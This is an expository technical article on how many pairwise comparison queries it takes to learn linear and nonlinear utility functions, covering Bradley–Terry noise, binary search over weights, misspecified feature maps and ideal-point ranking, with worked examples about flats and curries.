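# Active learning of nonlinear utility functions from pairwise comparisons, and how many questions it takes

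## Utilities, pairwise comparisons and how questions are counted

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person values more. Economists and philosophers have long used utility functions to describe choice. Engineers now also try to learn them from people to recommend products, train language models or match kidney donors with patients. Hardly anyone can write down their own utility function, and most people struggle to put a number on even one outcome. They can much more easily say which of two outcomes they prefer, so a learner (the program that estimates the utility function) often has only these pairwise comparisons to work from.

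Answering comparisons takes attention, and people will answer only so many. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), volunteers compared possible results of a heart transplant system. Those who finished answered about 40 comparisons each, and those who gave up did so after 8.3 on average. It therefore matters which comparisons the learner asks for. In passive learning the pairs arrive at random, while in active learning the learner picks each pair based on earlier answers, which in good cases cuts the number of comparisons exponentially. How much of this reduction remains when the utility is nonlinear depends a good deal on what "nonlinear" means.

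### Outcomes, features and answers

An outcome is whatever the person compares: a flat to rent, a robot's path, a policy for allocating hearts. The learner has a description of it as a list of features x = (x1, …, xd), such as a flat's floor area and its rent. A feature map φ turns that list into numbers φ(x), and the most studied family of utilities multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

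u(x) = w·φ(x) = w1φ1(x) + … + wmφm(x)

The learner knows φ and has to find the weights w. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses this form and also requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1.

A query is one pairwise comparison, which asks whether the person prefers A or B. If the answers are noise-free, the person always picks the outcome with the higher utility, so the answer depends only on the sign of u(A) − u(B). In the weighted family, this difference equals w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). An answer therefore places w on one side of a plane whose direction the learner knows.

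Real people contradict themselves, mostly when the two options are close. The Bradley–Terry model captures this by letting the probability of choosing A over B be

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

A gap of zero gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Ge and colleagues place the Bradley–Terry model in a larger family, in which a random disturbance is added to each outcome's utility and the person picks the outcome with the higher total. If the difference between the two disturbances follows a logistic distribution, the result is Bradley–Terry, and if it follows a Gaussian distribution, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Zilberstein and colleagues instead assume that participants can err only when the two utilities lie within some margin δ of each other. Answers about larger gaps are then always right, whereas Bradley–Terry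 allows mistakes at any gap.

### What makes a utility nonlinear

All of the utilities above are feature-based, meaning that someone can compute them from features. Take

u = 2·(rooms) − 0.1·(minutes' walk to the station).

This utility can also score a flat that comes on the market tomorrow, which a table of scores for fifty named flats could not do. It is additive, meaning that it sums a separate term for each feature, so for every flat, one more room makes up for a 20-minute walk.

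The mildest kind of nonlinearity keeps the utility additive. Suppose a tenant cares less about extra space as a flat grows, so that u = w1·√area − w2·rent. This utility is nonlinear in area but still linear in the unknown weights w1 and w2. Once the learner replaces area with its square root, the problem is linear again and takes the same number of queries. Building the queries may take extra work, because a learner that needs a particular value of the transformed features φ(x) has to find an outcome x that produces it. Ge and colleagues point out that inverting φ can be slow to compute, even though it adds no queries. The larger risk is misspecification, where the true utility lies outside the family the learner assumes, for example because somebody chose a square root when a logarithm would have been right.

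Interactions between features are a different matter. Let x1 be the floor a flat is on and let x2 be 1 if the building has a lift and 0 if it does not, and take

u = −x1 + 3·x1·x2.

Suppose each extra floor lowers a flat's utility by one unit if the building has no lift, because of the stairs, but raises it by two if there is a lift, because of the view. A utility like this, in which the value of changing one feature depends on the levels of others, is feature-dependent. It is still feature-based, and it is linear in its weights if the feature map includes the product of the two features: φ(x) = (x1, x1·x2) with w = (−1, 3), where x1 is the floor and x2 is 1 if there is a lift and 0 otherwise. However, there may be many such products. Ten yes-or-no features need ten weights if the utility is additive, 55 if any pair may interact, and 1,023 if any group may. A learner that does not know which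 features interact must include all of those weights in its model or search for the few that matter.

A utility function can contain a product of features even when the preferences it represents involve no interaction. If both features are positive, u = x1·x2 seems to make the value of each feature depend on the other, but its logarithm, ln x1 + ln x2, is additive and ranks every pair of outcomes the same way. No such rescaling makes the utility additive in the example of the flat with the lift. A higher floor is better in one building and worse in another, which an additive utility cannot represent, and an increasing rescaling preserves every preference.

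In the broadest sense, a "nonlinear" utility has no fixed form. *Action*, a Stanford textbook chapter on making decisions under uncertain preferences, gives the examples of people who like intermediate difficulty best, who reach a point of saturation, or who respond to combinations of attributes. It models such utilities with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. A kernel, which measures how similar two outcomes are, makes similar outcomes likely to have similar utilities, and a lengthscale sets how far apart two outcomes must be before one carries little information about the other. The model assumes smoothness instead of a formula with weights to learn. Some such assumption is necessary. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if the learner knows only that more of each feature is never worse, even finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two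 people can take communication exponential in the number of features.

### What the answers can identify

Suppose a person prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday, and always answers accordingly. Utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff fit the answers, but so do 0, 0.01 and 1. Noise-free choices among sure outcomes determine only the order of the utilities, since any increasing transformation of the utility function u leads to the same choices.

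The holiday example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), which uses a second example to show the danger of averaging such numbers. One pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. A coin toss over the first pair averages 3 and a coin toss over the second averages 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble then averages 5 and seems better.

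Choices among lotteries supply the missing distances between utilities. The person chooses between Bangkok for certain and a gamble that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise, and p is varied until the two seem equally good. If that happens at p = 3/4, and assuming the person values a gamble at its average utility, Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. It is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set to 0 and Cardiff to 1, and 4 if they are set to 1 and 5. Such choices therefore determine the utility function up to a shift and a stretch. Because the shift and stretch are arbitrary, the utilities still can't be used to compare one person's gain with another's.

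Noise in the answers can also provide distances between utilities. Under Bradley–Terry, someone who picks Cardiff over Bangkok 73% of the time has a utility gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The frequency determines the size of the gap, so the only remaining freedom is to add the same constant to every utility. Estimating utilities for a fixed list of items requires the comparison graph to be strongly connected, a classical condition that *ResponseRank* (2025) repeats. This means that if every comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, there is a path along the arrows from any item to any other. An item that has never lost breaks the condition, and the best-fitting estimate of its utility is infinite.

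In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for tasks that unfold over many steps. Noisy comparisons of this kind leave strictly less ambiguity about the underlying reward than perfect ones. The result requires unlimited data and exactly the right form of noise, and many other kinds of noise carry no such information. The learner also needs to know how large the noise is. If a person might be twice as erratic as the learner supposes, the same choice frequencies fit utilities twice as far apart, so the scale of the utilities is again undetermined.

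Noisy choices do not reveal even the order of a person's utilities without some assumption about how the noise is distributed. If the noise can be lopsided, a person may choose A 60 times in 100 although B has the higher average utility. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can supply the missing information, under a condition that standard models of choice in economics and psychology satisfy.

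Weights can be recovered from noise-free choices among sure outcomes partly because the learner assumes that utility is linear in the features. The functions u = w·x and u³ rank all outcomes identically, but u³ is not linear in x, so the assumption rules it out. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant also leaves the ranking unchanged, and Zilberstein and colleagues remove this ambiguity by making the weights sum to 1. The ranking of sure outcomes does determine the ratio of two weights, which is the rate at which one feature trades for another. But the spacing of the utilities comes from the linear formula, so someone who uses the learned u to choose between gambles is relying on an assumption that the answers could not test, since they would have been the same under u³.

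### Predicting answers, recovering the utility, finding the best outcome

A learner can predict a person's answers perfectly while knowing nothing about the weights. Suppose that in every pair one flat is better on every feature. The person always takes the better flat, as the learner predicts, and every set of non-negative weights fits these answers equally well. Ge and colleagues used pairs of this kind to prove that passive learning from noise-free answers cannot always recover the weights from any finite amount of data. Predicting further answers on random pairs is much easier. A number of comparisons proportional to (m + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough for the learner to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of them, with probability at least 1 − δ. With Bradley–Terry noise, answers give information about the weights even when one flat is better on every feature, because how often the person takes the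 worse flat depends on the utility gap, which depends on the weights.

Finding the best outcome can require less than either. Someone renting one flat out of a hundred doesn't need to know the order of the other ninety-nine. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that when the learned utilities used to improve language models serve only to pick the highest-scoring candidate, they need to get the order right but don't need to give calibrated probabilities. Skalse and colleagues point out that order isn't enough when actions have uncertain results, because the best choice then also depends on the distances between utilities.

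A recommendation service that learns by showing people outcomes should show them good ones even while it is still learning. Its measure of success is regret, the utility lost, summed over rounds, by presenting outcomes worse than the best one. If the only goal is to measure a person's utility, the learner can show them two terrible flats, provided the comparison is informative.

The heart transplant study pursued all of these aims in turn. It described each outcome by six features, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance hearts travel. The learner sought to estimate each of 26 people's weights to within 0.05, which took between 17 and 74 queries per person. Each person then answered ten random comparisons, and the learned utilities predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding pairs that people said were too close to call. Zilberstein and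 colleagues then averaged the weights across people and optimised an allocation policy for those average weights. In simulation, the policy reached 95% of the utility attainable with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American rules.

Those figures are not equally strong evidence. The 0.05 guarantee assumes noise-free answers and a linear utility, but people's answers disagreed with their own fitted weights a quarter of the time, so these assumptions do not fully hold. Most of the disagreements were near-ties, however, and allowing a margin of 0.1 in utility raises the agreement to 91.2%. The 95% is measured against the learned average utility, so it tests the optimiser and would be just as high if the weights were wrong.

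### One weight, seven answers

The version space is the set of utility functions consistent with the answers so far. Each answer makes a cut, which removes the functions that disagree with it. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta) describes the learner's task as shrinking the diameter of the version space until any remaining function is accurate enough. Query complexity is the number of queries that a particular method needs, or that any method must use, to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence.

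One unknown weight is enough to see the mechanism. Score flats from 0 to 1 for quiet (x1) and for closeness to work (x2), and let

u = w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2.

At the start, w may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner chooses a threshold t and offers A = (1 − t, 0) against B = (0, t). The utilities are w(1 − t) and (1 − w)t, and their difference is w − t, so the person prefers A exactly when w > t. The learner can therefore halve the remaining interval with each answer by setting t at its midpoint. For a person whose true weight is 0.3, the search runs as follows.

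| Query | Threshold t | Choice | Interval left for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | B | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | A | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | B | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | B | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | A | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.296875 | A | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |
| 7 | 0.3046875 | B | 0.296875 to 0.3046875 |

Seven queries leave an interval of width 1/128. Twenty would leave one narrower than a millionth.

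A passive learner gets its thresholds at random. Once the interval has shrunk to a tenth of its original width, the learner can already work out the answers to nine in ten random queries. To find the expected width after n queries, suppose that w and the thresholds are all uniform between 0 and 1. These n + 1 random points split the line into n + 2 gaps of average length 1/(n + 2). The interval around w consists of the gaps on either side of it, so its expected width is 2/(n + 2), which is 1/128 when n = 254. Halving the width again takes the active learner one more query and the passive learner about as many more as it has already used. In Dasgupta's general form of this result for thresholds on a line, reaching error ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels, compared with log(1/ε) using binary search.

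The search in the table relies on query synthesis, which lets the learner construct any pair. But there may be no flat that scores exactly 0.6953125 for quiet and zero for closeness. The alternative is to choose from a pool, a fixed set of pairs. In this example, a pool works almost as well. The learner can sort the 254 random pairs by threshold and run a binary search over the sorted list, and at most eight answers determine how the person would answer all of them. For some utilities with more unknowns, no query removes more than a small fraction of the version space.

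Noise becomes a bigger problem as the search brings t closer to w, because the utility gap is w − t and each pair comes closer to a tie. Under Bradley–Terry, the person with w = 0.3 picks A 45% of the time in the first query and 49.9% of the time in the seventh. Ge and colleagues handle noise by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, about 600 repeats make the first majority 95% reliable, but the seventh needs about a million. That number is so large partly because these utilities span only 0 to 1 while the noise has a fixed size. Multiplying the utilities by ten reduces the million to about 11,000.

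A learner that assumes the noise model is correct can do better by avoiding ties. It can repeatedly ask the person to choose between the quietest flat, (1, 0), and the closest one, (0, 1). The utility gap is 2w − 1, and a person with w = 0.3 chooses the quiet flat 40.1% of the time. Without noise, this query would show only that w is below one half. With Bradley–Terry noise, the learner can estimate w from how often the person chooses the quiet flat. On the original scale, about 68,000 answers reduce the standard error to 1/256. A learner that aims to predict choices can instead decline to predict near-ties. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proved that a learner allowed to abstain on uncertain cases, with a controlled penalty, regains the exponential saving without assuming that noise is low.

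## Searching for the weights when the features are known

Suppose the learner knows the feature map φ, which may be nonlinear, and lacks only the weights w in u(x) = w·φ(x). Ge and colleagues studied how many comparisons it takes to learn w when φ has values between 0 and 1 and the m weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For a pair of outcomes A and B, let Δ = φ(A) − φ(B), so the utility gap is w·Δ. The nonlinearity of φ affects which differences Δ the learner can produce, but not what the learner can infer about w from an answer for a given Δ.

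### Learning from random pairs

If the answers are noise-free, linear programming finds weights that fit all of them. These weights are likely to predict well, because weights that often mispredict are unlikely to fit many random answers. For example, weights that would mispredict 5% of random pairs have only a 0.95^100 chance, about 0.6%, of agreeing with 100 random answers. There are infinitely many candidates for w, but the number of different sets of answers they can give to n pairs grows like n^m, not 2^n. Up to a logarithmic factor, this argument gives the figure of (m + log(1/δ))/ε random pairs for an error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ.

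Noise hurts prediction most when many pairs are near-ties. Ge and colleagues show that a polynomial number of pairs is still enough under Bradley–Terry or Thurstone–Mosteller noise, provided the pairs are not concentrated near any one plane. Without such a restriction, the answer to every pair could be nearly random, making efficient learning impossible.

Recovering the weights is a different problem, because even a large dataset may not determine them. If A beats B on every feature in every pair, then every set of weights fits the answers, including w = (1, 0, …, 0) for a person who cares only about the first feature and w = (0, 1, 0, …, 0) for one who cares only about the second. These two vectors are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2 ≈ 0.71 away from one of them. Whatever rule the learner uses and however many pairs it sees, its estimate for at least one of these two people will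 be that far off at least half the time. A dataset that mostly compares good outcomes with bad ones comes close to this situation. So does one that repeats a single pair, because the repeats don't rule out any more weights.

Bradley–Terry noise rescues the first of these datasets. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed maximum likelihood, which picks the weights ŵ that make the observed answers most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ,

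(ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w) ≤ C²·(m + log(1/δ))/n,

where Σ is the average of ΔΔᵀ over the n pairs. Multiplied out, the left-hand side is the average squared error in the utility gaps of the pairs the person compared. The learner is therefore sure to get those gaps right, but different weights may produce the same gaps. If every flat in the data with an extra unit of space also has an extra unit of light, the answers determine the sum of the two weights and nothing about how to divide it.

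The smallest eigenvalue of Σ, λ, measures this problem. It is the average squared size of Δ along the direction in which the pairs differ least. If λ is positive, the squared distance between ŵ and w is at most 1/λ times the bound above, so getting within ε takes on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/(λε²) pairs. (Ge and colleagues write 1/ε instead of 1/ε² because their ε measures the squared distance.) When there are several features, repeating a single pair gives λ = 0, with or without noise.

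The constant C also matters. In the version Zhu and colleagues prove, C² includes a factor 1/γ², where γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^−R) and R bounds the size of the utilities. This factor is about 26 for R = 1 and about 22,600 for R = 5. When gaps are wide, most answers are almost certain in advance, so the learner gains little from them. Ge and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of noise. If F(z) is the probability of choosing A at a utility gap of z, they require F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) to stay above some positive number. Bradley–Terry meets this condition only when the gaps are bounded, which features between 0 and 1 ensure.

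Poor coverage can also lead to a bad choice. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four outcomes in which choosing the outcome with the highest estimated utility loses at least 0.1 on average, however many answers the learner has. They instead score each option by the lowest utility consistent with the data, which penalises options that rarely appear in the comparisons.

### Cutting the version space one axis at a time

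A learner that builds its own pairs doesn't have to hope for good coverage. At the start, the version space contains all non-negative weights that sum to 1. This is a line segment for two features, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four, and each corner represents a person who cares about one feature only. Ge and colleagues lay m − 1 perpendicular axes inside this shape and, in the noise-free case, work along each in turn:

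1. Measure the length of the version space along the current axis. If it is at most 2ε/√(m − 1), move to the next axis.
2. Place a cut halfway along, at right angles to the axis.
3. Find the vector v for which w·v is zero on the cut, positive on one side and negative on the other.
4. Invert φ to find two outcomes with φ(A) − φ(B) = v, and ask which one the person prefers.
5. Keep the half that agrees with the answer, and return to step 1.

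Step 3 always has a solution because the weights sum to 1. For example, w1 > t is equivalent to w1 − t(w1 + … + wm) > 0, which gives the vector v = (1 − t, −t, …, −t). The person then prefers A exactly when w1 > t.

The bound on the number of queries follows from some geometry. When the search ends, w lies in a box with m − 1 sides, each at most 2ε/√(m − 1) long. Half the diagonal of such a box is at most

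(√(m − 1)/2) × 2ε/√(m − 1) = ε,

so the centre of the box is within ε of w. No two points in the original version space are more than √2 apart, so each axis needs about log2(√(m − 1)/(√2·ε)) halvings. Multiplying by the m − 1 axes gives a total on the order of m log(√m/ε). With six features and ε = 0.05, this is five cuts on each of five axes, or 25 queries.

An approximate inverse of φ is good enough. Ge and colleagues allow each cut to miss the middle by up to a tenth of the current length, so each cut still removes at least two fifths of that length. The search then takes about a third more queries, but the order of growth stays the same. No other scheme could save much, since Zilberstein and colleagues proved that any scheme needs at least on the order of m log(1/ε) noise-free comparisons.

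Zilberstein and colleagues tested this algorithm, which they called attribute-wise binary search, in simulations with six features. It needed about as many queries as their own method and fewer than the other methods they tried. Random querying did not reach the target accuracy within 250 queries.

The exponential saving from binary search on one weight therefore extends to many weights, and every additional m − 1 queries halve the error.

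### An example with curved features

Take the earlier flats, scored from 0 to 1 for quiet (x1) and closeness to work (x2), and let

u = w√x1 + (1 − w)x2².

The first improvements in quiet count most, while closeness counts for little until the flat is very close. Here φ(x) = (√x1, x2²). To test whether w exceeds a threshold t, the learner needs v = (1 − t, −t). The outcome A = ((1 − t)², 0) has φ(A) = (1 − t, 0), and the outcome B = (0, √t) has φ(B) = (0, t). The utility gap is

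w(1 − t) − (1 − w)t = w − t,

exactly as in the earlier linear search. For the same person, with w = 0.3, the search begins as follows.

| Threshold t | Outcome A | Outcome B | u(A) | u(B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.25, 0) | (0, 0.707) | 0.15 | 0.35 | B |
| 0.25 | (0.5625, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.225 | 0.175 | A |
| 0.375 | (0.391, 0) | (0, 0.612) | 0.1875 | 0.2625 | B |

The choices are the same as before, so the curvature costs no extra queries.

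That is only true if the learner has the right curves. Suppose it wrongly assumes the utility is w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2. To test t = 0.5, it offers (0.5, 0) against (0, 0.5). The true utilities are 0.212 and 0.175, so the person picks the first, and the learner discards every weight below 0.5, including the correct one. The search then settles near w = 0.54, and the answers don't reveal the error because a linear utility with that weight fits all of them. Yet the learner would predict that the person prefers the quietest flat, (1, 0), to the closest one, (0, 1), although their true utilities are 0.3 and 0.7. A few random queries at the end would expose the mistake, but a search that only bisects doesn't include them. Ge and colleagues cover only utilities linear in a given φ, and leave more general families, such as neural networks, to future work.

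### What noise does to the search

Bisection assumes that every answer is correct. If the person with w = 0.3 chooses A by mistake when t = 0.5, the learner permanently rules out the true weight, and later correct answers can only bring the estimate down to 0.5. Zilberstein and colleagues simulated such mistakes by adding a random disturbance of up to δ to each utility gap. As δ grew, the error of attribute-wise binary search rose faster than that of any other method they tested, and their own method had 30% less error.

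Their method starts by keeping all weights that violate the answers by no more than a small margin. For each new query, it finds a central point among the remaining weights and offers two outcomes that a person with those weights would value equally, chosen along the direction in which the weights are least certain. After 30 such queries, it switches to a slower procedure that is guaranteed to finish. Its proved bound grows with the square of the number of features, which is worse than the bound of Ge and colleagues. For use with people, robustness to a few bad answers seems to matter more than the better bound.

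Ge and colleagues ask each query T times and take a majority vote. Let p0 be the probability of a correct answer at a utility gap of ε/√(m − 1), which is about the smallest gap the search has to resolve. If the count is more than T(p0 − 1/2)/2 from an even split, the learner keeps the half of the version space that agrees with the majority. Otherwise, it treats w as lying almost on the cut, records the cut and moves on to the next axis. The estimate of w is a point where the recorded cuts meet.

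The proof bounds the chance of a misleading vote by exp(−T(p0 − 1/2)²/4), using Hoeffding's inequality. Let K be the number of cuts, which is on the order of m log(√m/ε) as before. For all K votes to be reliable together with probability 1 − δ, each may fail with probability of only about δ/K, which requires

T ≈ 4·ln(K/δ)/(p0 − 1/2)².

The total number of answers is K times T. Ge and colleagues' theorem gives only log(1/δ)/(p0 − 1/2)², omitting the factor m log(√m/ε) that appears in the last step of their proof.

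Under Bradley–Terry noise, the probability of a correct answer at a small gap g is about 1/2 + g/4. Setting g = ε/√(m − 1) gives 1/(p0 − 1/2)² ≈ 16(m − 1)/ε², so each cut needs on the order of m/ε² repeats and the whole search needs on the order of m²/ε², times logarithmic factors. Even in an easy case, with a gap of 0.1, the person gives the right answer only 52.5% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,400 repeats are enough to make the majority 95% reliable. That bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives a requirement closer to 1,100. With six features, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula for T gives about 800,000 repeats for each of the 25 cuts, or 20 million answers in all.

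Ge and colleagues give a much lower figure because they simplify the number of repeats needed under the Bradley–Terry model to log(1/δ)/exp(ε/√m). They conclude that active learning needs far fewer answers than passive learning here too. But that expression hardly changes as ε shrinks, whereas the number of repeats needed grows without limit as the gap closes. The total number of answers is still polynomial in m and 1/ε, as they say, but active learning can need more answers than passive learning. If the six features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, λ is 1/6, and a standard large-sample calculation gives about 110,000 random pairs for maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy. Majority voting needs fewer answers than this passive method only when random pairs cover some direction very badly.

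The search uses most of its answers on near-ties, and the majority vote then keeps which side won but not by how much. For this kind of noise, Zhu and colleagues suggest instead comparing outcomes whose feature difference the earlier pairs cover worst. A simple way to spread the pairs is to divide the features at random each time, giving A the top level of one group and B the top level of the other. This raises λ from 1/6 to 1 and reduces the requirement to around 20,000 answers. The saving is useful, but it is a constant factor rather than an exponential one, and no choice of pairs can avoid the limit set by the information in noisy answers.

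Exponential savings are still possible when the noise is milder. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) assumes that each answer is wrong with the same probability ρ, however close the two options are. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible weight directions and picks each query so that the directions favouring each option hold half the probability. If ρ is 0.1, an answer multiplies the probability of the directions that agree with it by 1.8 and the probability of the others by 0.2. A wrong answer makes the true weights less probable but doesn't eliminate them, so later answers can restore their probability.

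Chen and colleagues solve the problem two dimensions at a time. In two dimensions, their search takes on the order of log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) answers, while majority voting takes log(1/ε)·(log log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)). They therefore prove that repeating queries is wasteful, but majority voting is still logarithmic in 1/ε when the error rate is constant. The factor of m/ε² in each cut arises because Bradley–Terry answers become nearly random close to a tie.

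People's answers look more like the second kind of noise. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked volunteers which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals departed from their own usual answer about 1% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed, and an average of 10–18% of the time on pairs that divided the group. They also changed their answers more on questions they found difficult. A single error rate for all questions does not fit this pattern, although the study did not test the Bradley–Terry formula itself.

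### Building the pairs and asking them of people

Both algorithms of Ge and colleagues fix one outcome of every pair at x = 0 and look for another whose features are φ(0) + v. A useful v must have both positive and negative entries, because otherwise one outcome is at least as good on every feature and everyone gives the same answer. But if every feature is at its lowest at x = 0, as when φ(0) = 0 and no feature can be negative, v cannot have negative entries, so the learner can build only the uninformative pairs of the counterexample.

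The learner can fix this by putting the positive entries of v into one outcome and the negative entries, with their signs reversed, into the other, as in the example with √x1 and x2². It can also start from an outcome with mid-range feature values and scale v down until both outcomes are possible. Without noise, scaling doesn't change the answer, because only the sign of w·v matters. Under Bradley–Terry noise, however, halving v halves the utility gap and quadruples the number of repeats needed.

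An outcome with the required features must also exist. Ge and colleagues assume that the learner can invert φ as precisely as it likes. To reduce computing time, they suggest linear programming for maps that only scale, mix and shift the features, and approximate methods such as Newton's for others. These methods cannot help if no outcome has the required features. With φ(x) = (x1, x2, x1·x2), for instance, testing the interaction's weight directly would require an outcome with less of both features and more of their product.

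A made-up outcome can make no sense to the person who has to judge it. For example, it is hard to have an opinion about a flat with a quietness score of 0.391 and no closeness to work. Ge and colleagues reply that other researchers have successfully generated artificial training examples for text classification, and that language-model developers already curate the pairs they show to people. They concede that practical tricks may be necessary, and their presentation of the work ends by asking how to make sure that made-up queries are meaningful.

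Zilberstein and colleagues partly address this problem by avoiding extreme outcomes and keeping both options near the centre of the current estimate. They then translate the scores into familiar units, so a participant might compare 9.7 years of life gained per donor with 10.4. The options are still hypothetical, and 22 people abandoned the survey while 26 finished it.

If the model is right, an error of ε in w changes the utility of any outcome by at most ε√m, whether or not the outcome resembles the ones in the queries. Recovering the weights therefore largely answers a related objection, that a learner with no particular population of outcomes in mind may learn something that does not generalise. If φ is wrong, there is no such guarantee, as the example of the tenant whose weight came out at 0.54 shows.

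Majority voting also requires each repeat of a question to produce an independent answer. Someone who hears the same question 2,400 times in a row will remember their first answer and repeat it, so the vote will be unanimous even if that answer was wrong. Boerstler and colleagues disguised their repeats by swapping the patients left and right and reordering the features, and they spread the sessions over many days. Answers did vary under those conditions, so repeats can add information. However, models fitted to the same person's answers from different sessions made noticeably different predictions. If people decide differently from one day to the next, answers from the same day share an error that more repeats that day won't average out.

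The learner can avoid repeating a question, because many pairs make the same cut. Adding the same amounts to the features of both outcomes leaves Δ unchanged. In the example with curved features, the pair (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.707) tests whether w exceeds 0.5. The pair (0.5625, 0.5) and (0.0625, 0.866) tests the same thing with the same utility gap, but both flats now offer some quiet and some closeness. The learner can therefore count the answer to the second pair as another vote on the same cut. This relies on φ being right, since a utility with different curves or an interaction that φ omits would give the two pairs different gaps.

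## Ideal-point preferences and the ranking of many items

With non-negative weights, more of a feature is never worse. Many tastes have a peak instead. Someone may like curry moderately hot and slightly sweet, and like it less the further it strays from that in any direction. The ideal-point model places this person's favourite outcome at an unknown point w in the space of features and sets

u(x) = −‖x − w‖² = −(x1 − w1)² − … − (xd − wd)².

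Here w is a location, not a list of weights. The utility is additive, but the learner doesn't know where the peak is.

### Why a curved utility gives straight cuts

Multiplying out the square gives ‖p − w‖² = ‖p‖² − 2w·p + ‖w‖². The term ‖w‖² is the same for every item, so it cancels when the person compares p with q:

u(p) − u(q) = 2w·(p − q) − (‖p‖² − ‖q‖²).

The utility gap is linear in w and is zero on the hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that bisects the segment from p to q at right angles. The person prefers p exactly when w lies on p's side of the hyperplane.

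Suppose two curries have heat and sweetness scores p = (1, 3) and q = (5, 1). For a person whose ideal is (w1, w2), the utility of p minus the utility of q is −8w1 + 4w2 + 16, so choosing p means that w2 > 2w1 − 4. If the ideal is (2, 2), the utilities are −2 and −10, and their difference is 8, which matches the formula.

Dropping ‖w‖² leaves u(x) = 2w·x − ‖x‖², which is linear in the features x1, …, xd and ‖x‖². If the learner can cook any curry, it can therefore find each coordinate of w by binary search, much as it did for weights. The problem is harder when the learner has only a fixed list of n items, such as the recipes on a website. The only available cuts are then the planes halfway between two listed items, and the aim is often to rank the list rather than to locate w.

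### From n log n to d log n

Kevin Jamieson and Robert Nowak studied this problem in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011). They assumed that the learner knows every item's coordinates, and for their main result they also assumed that the answers contain no errors.

Without features, n items can be ranked in n! orders, and sorting them takes about n log2 n comparisons. Features make most of those orders impossible. If three curries differ only in heat, at levels 1, 2 and 3, nobody with an ideal point can rank the middle one last, because every ideal is closer to it than to at least one of the others. The n(n − 1)/2 planes between pairs of items divide the space into regions, and everyone whose ideal lies in the same region has the same ranking. Jamieson and Nowak showed that the number of regions grows like n^(2d), or about n^(2d)/(2^d·d!) with the constant included.

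The algorithm shuffles the items and adds them to the ranking one at a time. Before comparing a new item with one already ranked, it checks whether the plane between them cuts the region of ideal points that fit the answers so far. It asks the question only if the plane cuts the region. Otherwise the whole region lies on one side of the plane, so the earlier answers already imply this one.

Such cuts soon become rare, since with k items in place, a new plane passes through only about 2d/k² of the regions. The next item adds k new planes, so placing it takes on the order of 2d/k questions. The total over all n items is of order d log n, because the sum of 1/k grows like a logarithm. In three dimensions, the 500th item adds 499 possible comparisons, of which the learner can expect to ask on the order of 0.01.

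This average treats every possible ranking as equally likely. Ideal points scattered evenly through the space would produce some rankings more often than others, because some rankings correspond to much larger regions. Real people may also cluster where the regions are small.

In the worst case, most of the saving disappears. The learner must query every plane that borders the region containing w, because without that answer the region on the other side would fit too. In one dimension a region is an interval with at most two ends, so binary search over the midpoints always works. In two dimensions a region can have many sides. If n items are arranged in a ring around w, each slightly further from w than the one before, the region around w has n − 1 sides, and each side needs its own query. However, this person barely cares about the order, so a learner that accepted an approximate ranking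 would lose very little.

The counts below are orders of magnitude for 1,000 items in three dimensions.

| Method | Growth | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every pair | n²/2 | 500,000 |
| Sort without features | n log n | 10,000 |
| Use the ideal-point model, worst case | at least n − 1 | 1,000 or more |
| Use the ideal-point model, average | d log n | tens |

The 1,000 items have about 10^2568 conceivable orders, but only about 2 × 10^16 of them are possible in three dimensions. If those are equally likely, identifying the right one takes at least 54 yes-or-no answers on average. Taken literally, d log2 n gives only 30, which is too low.

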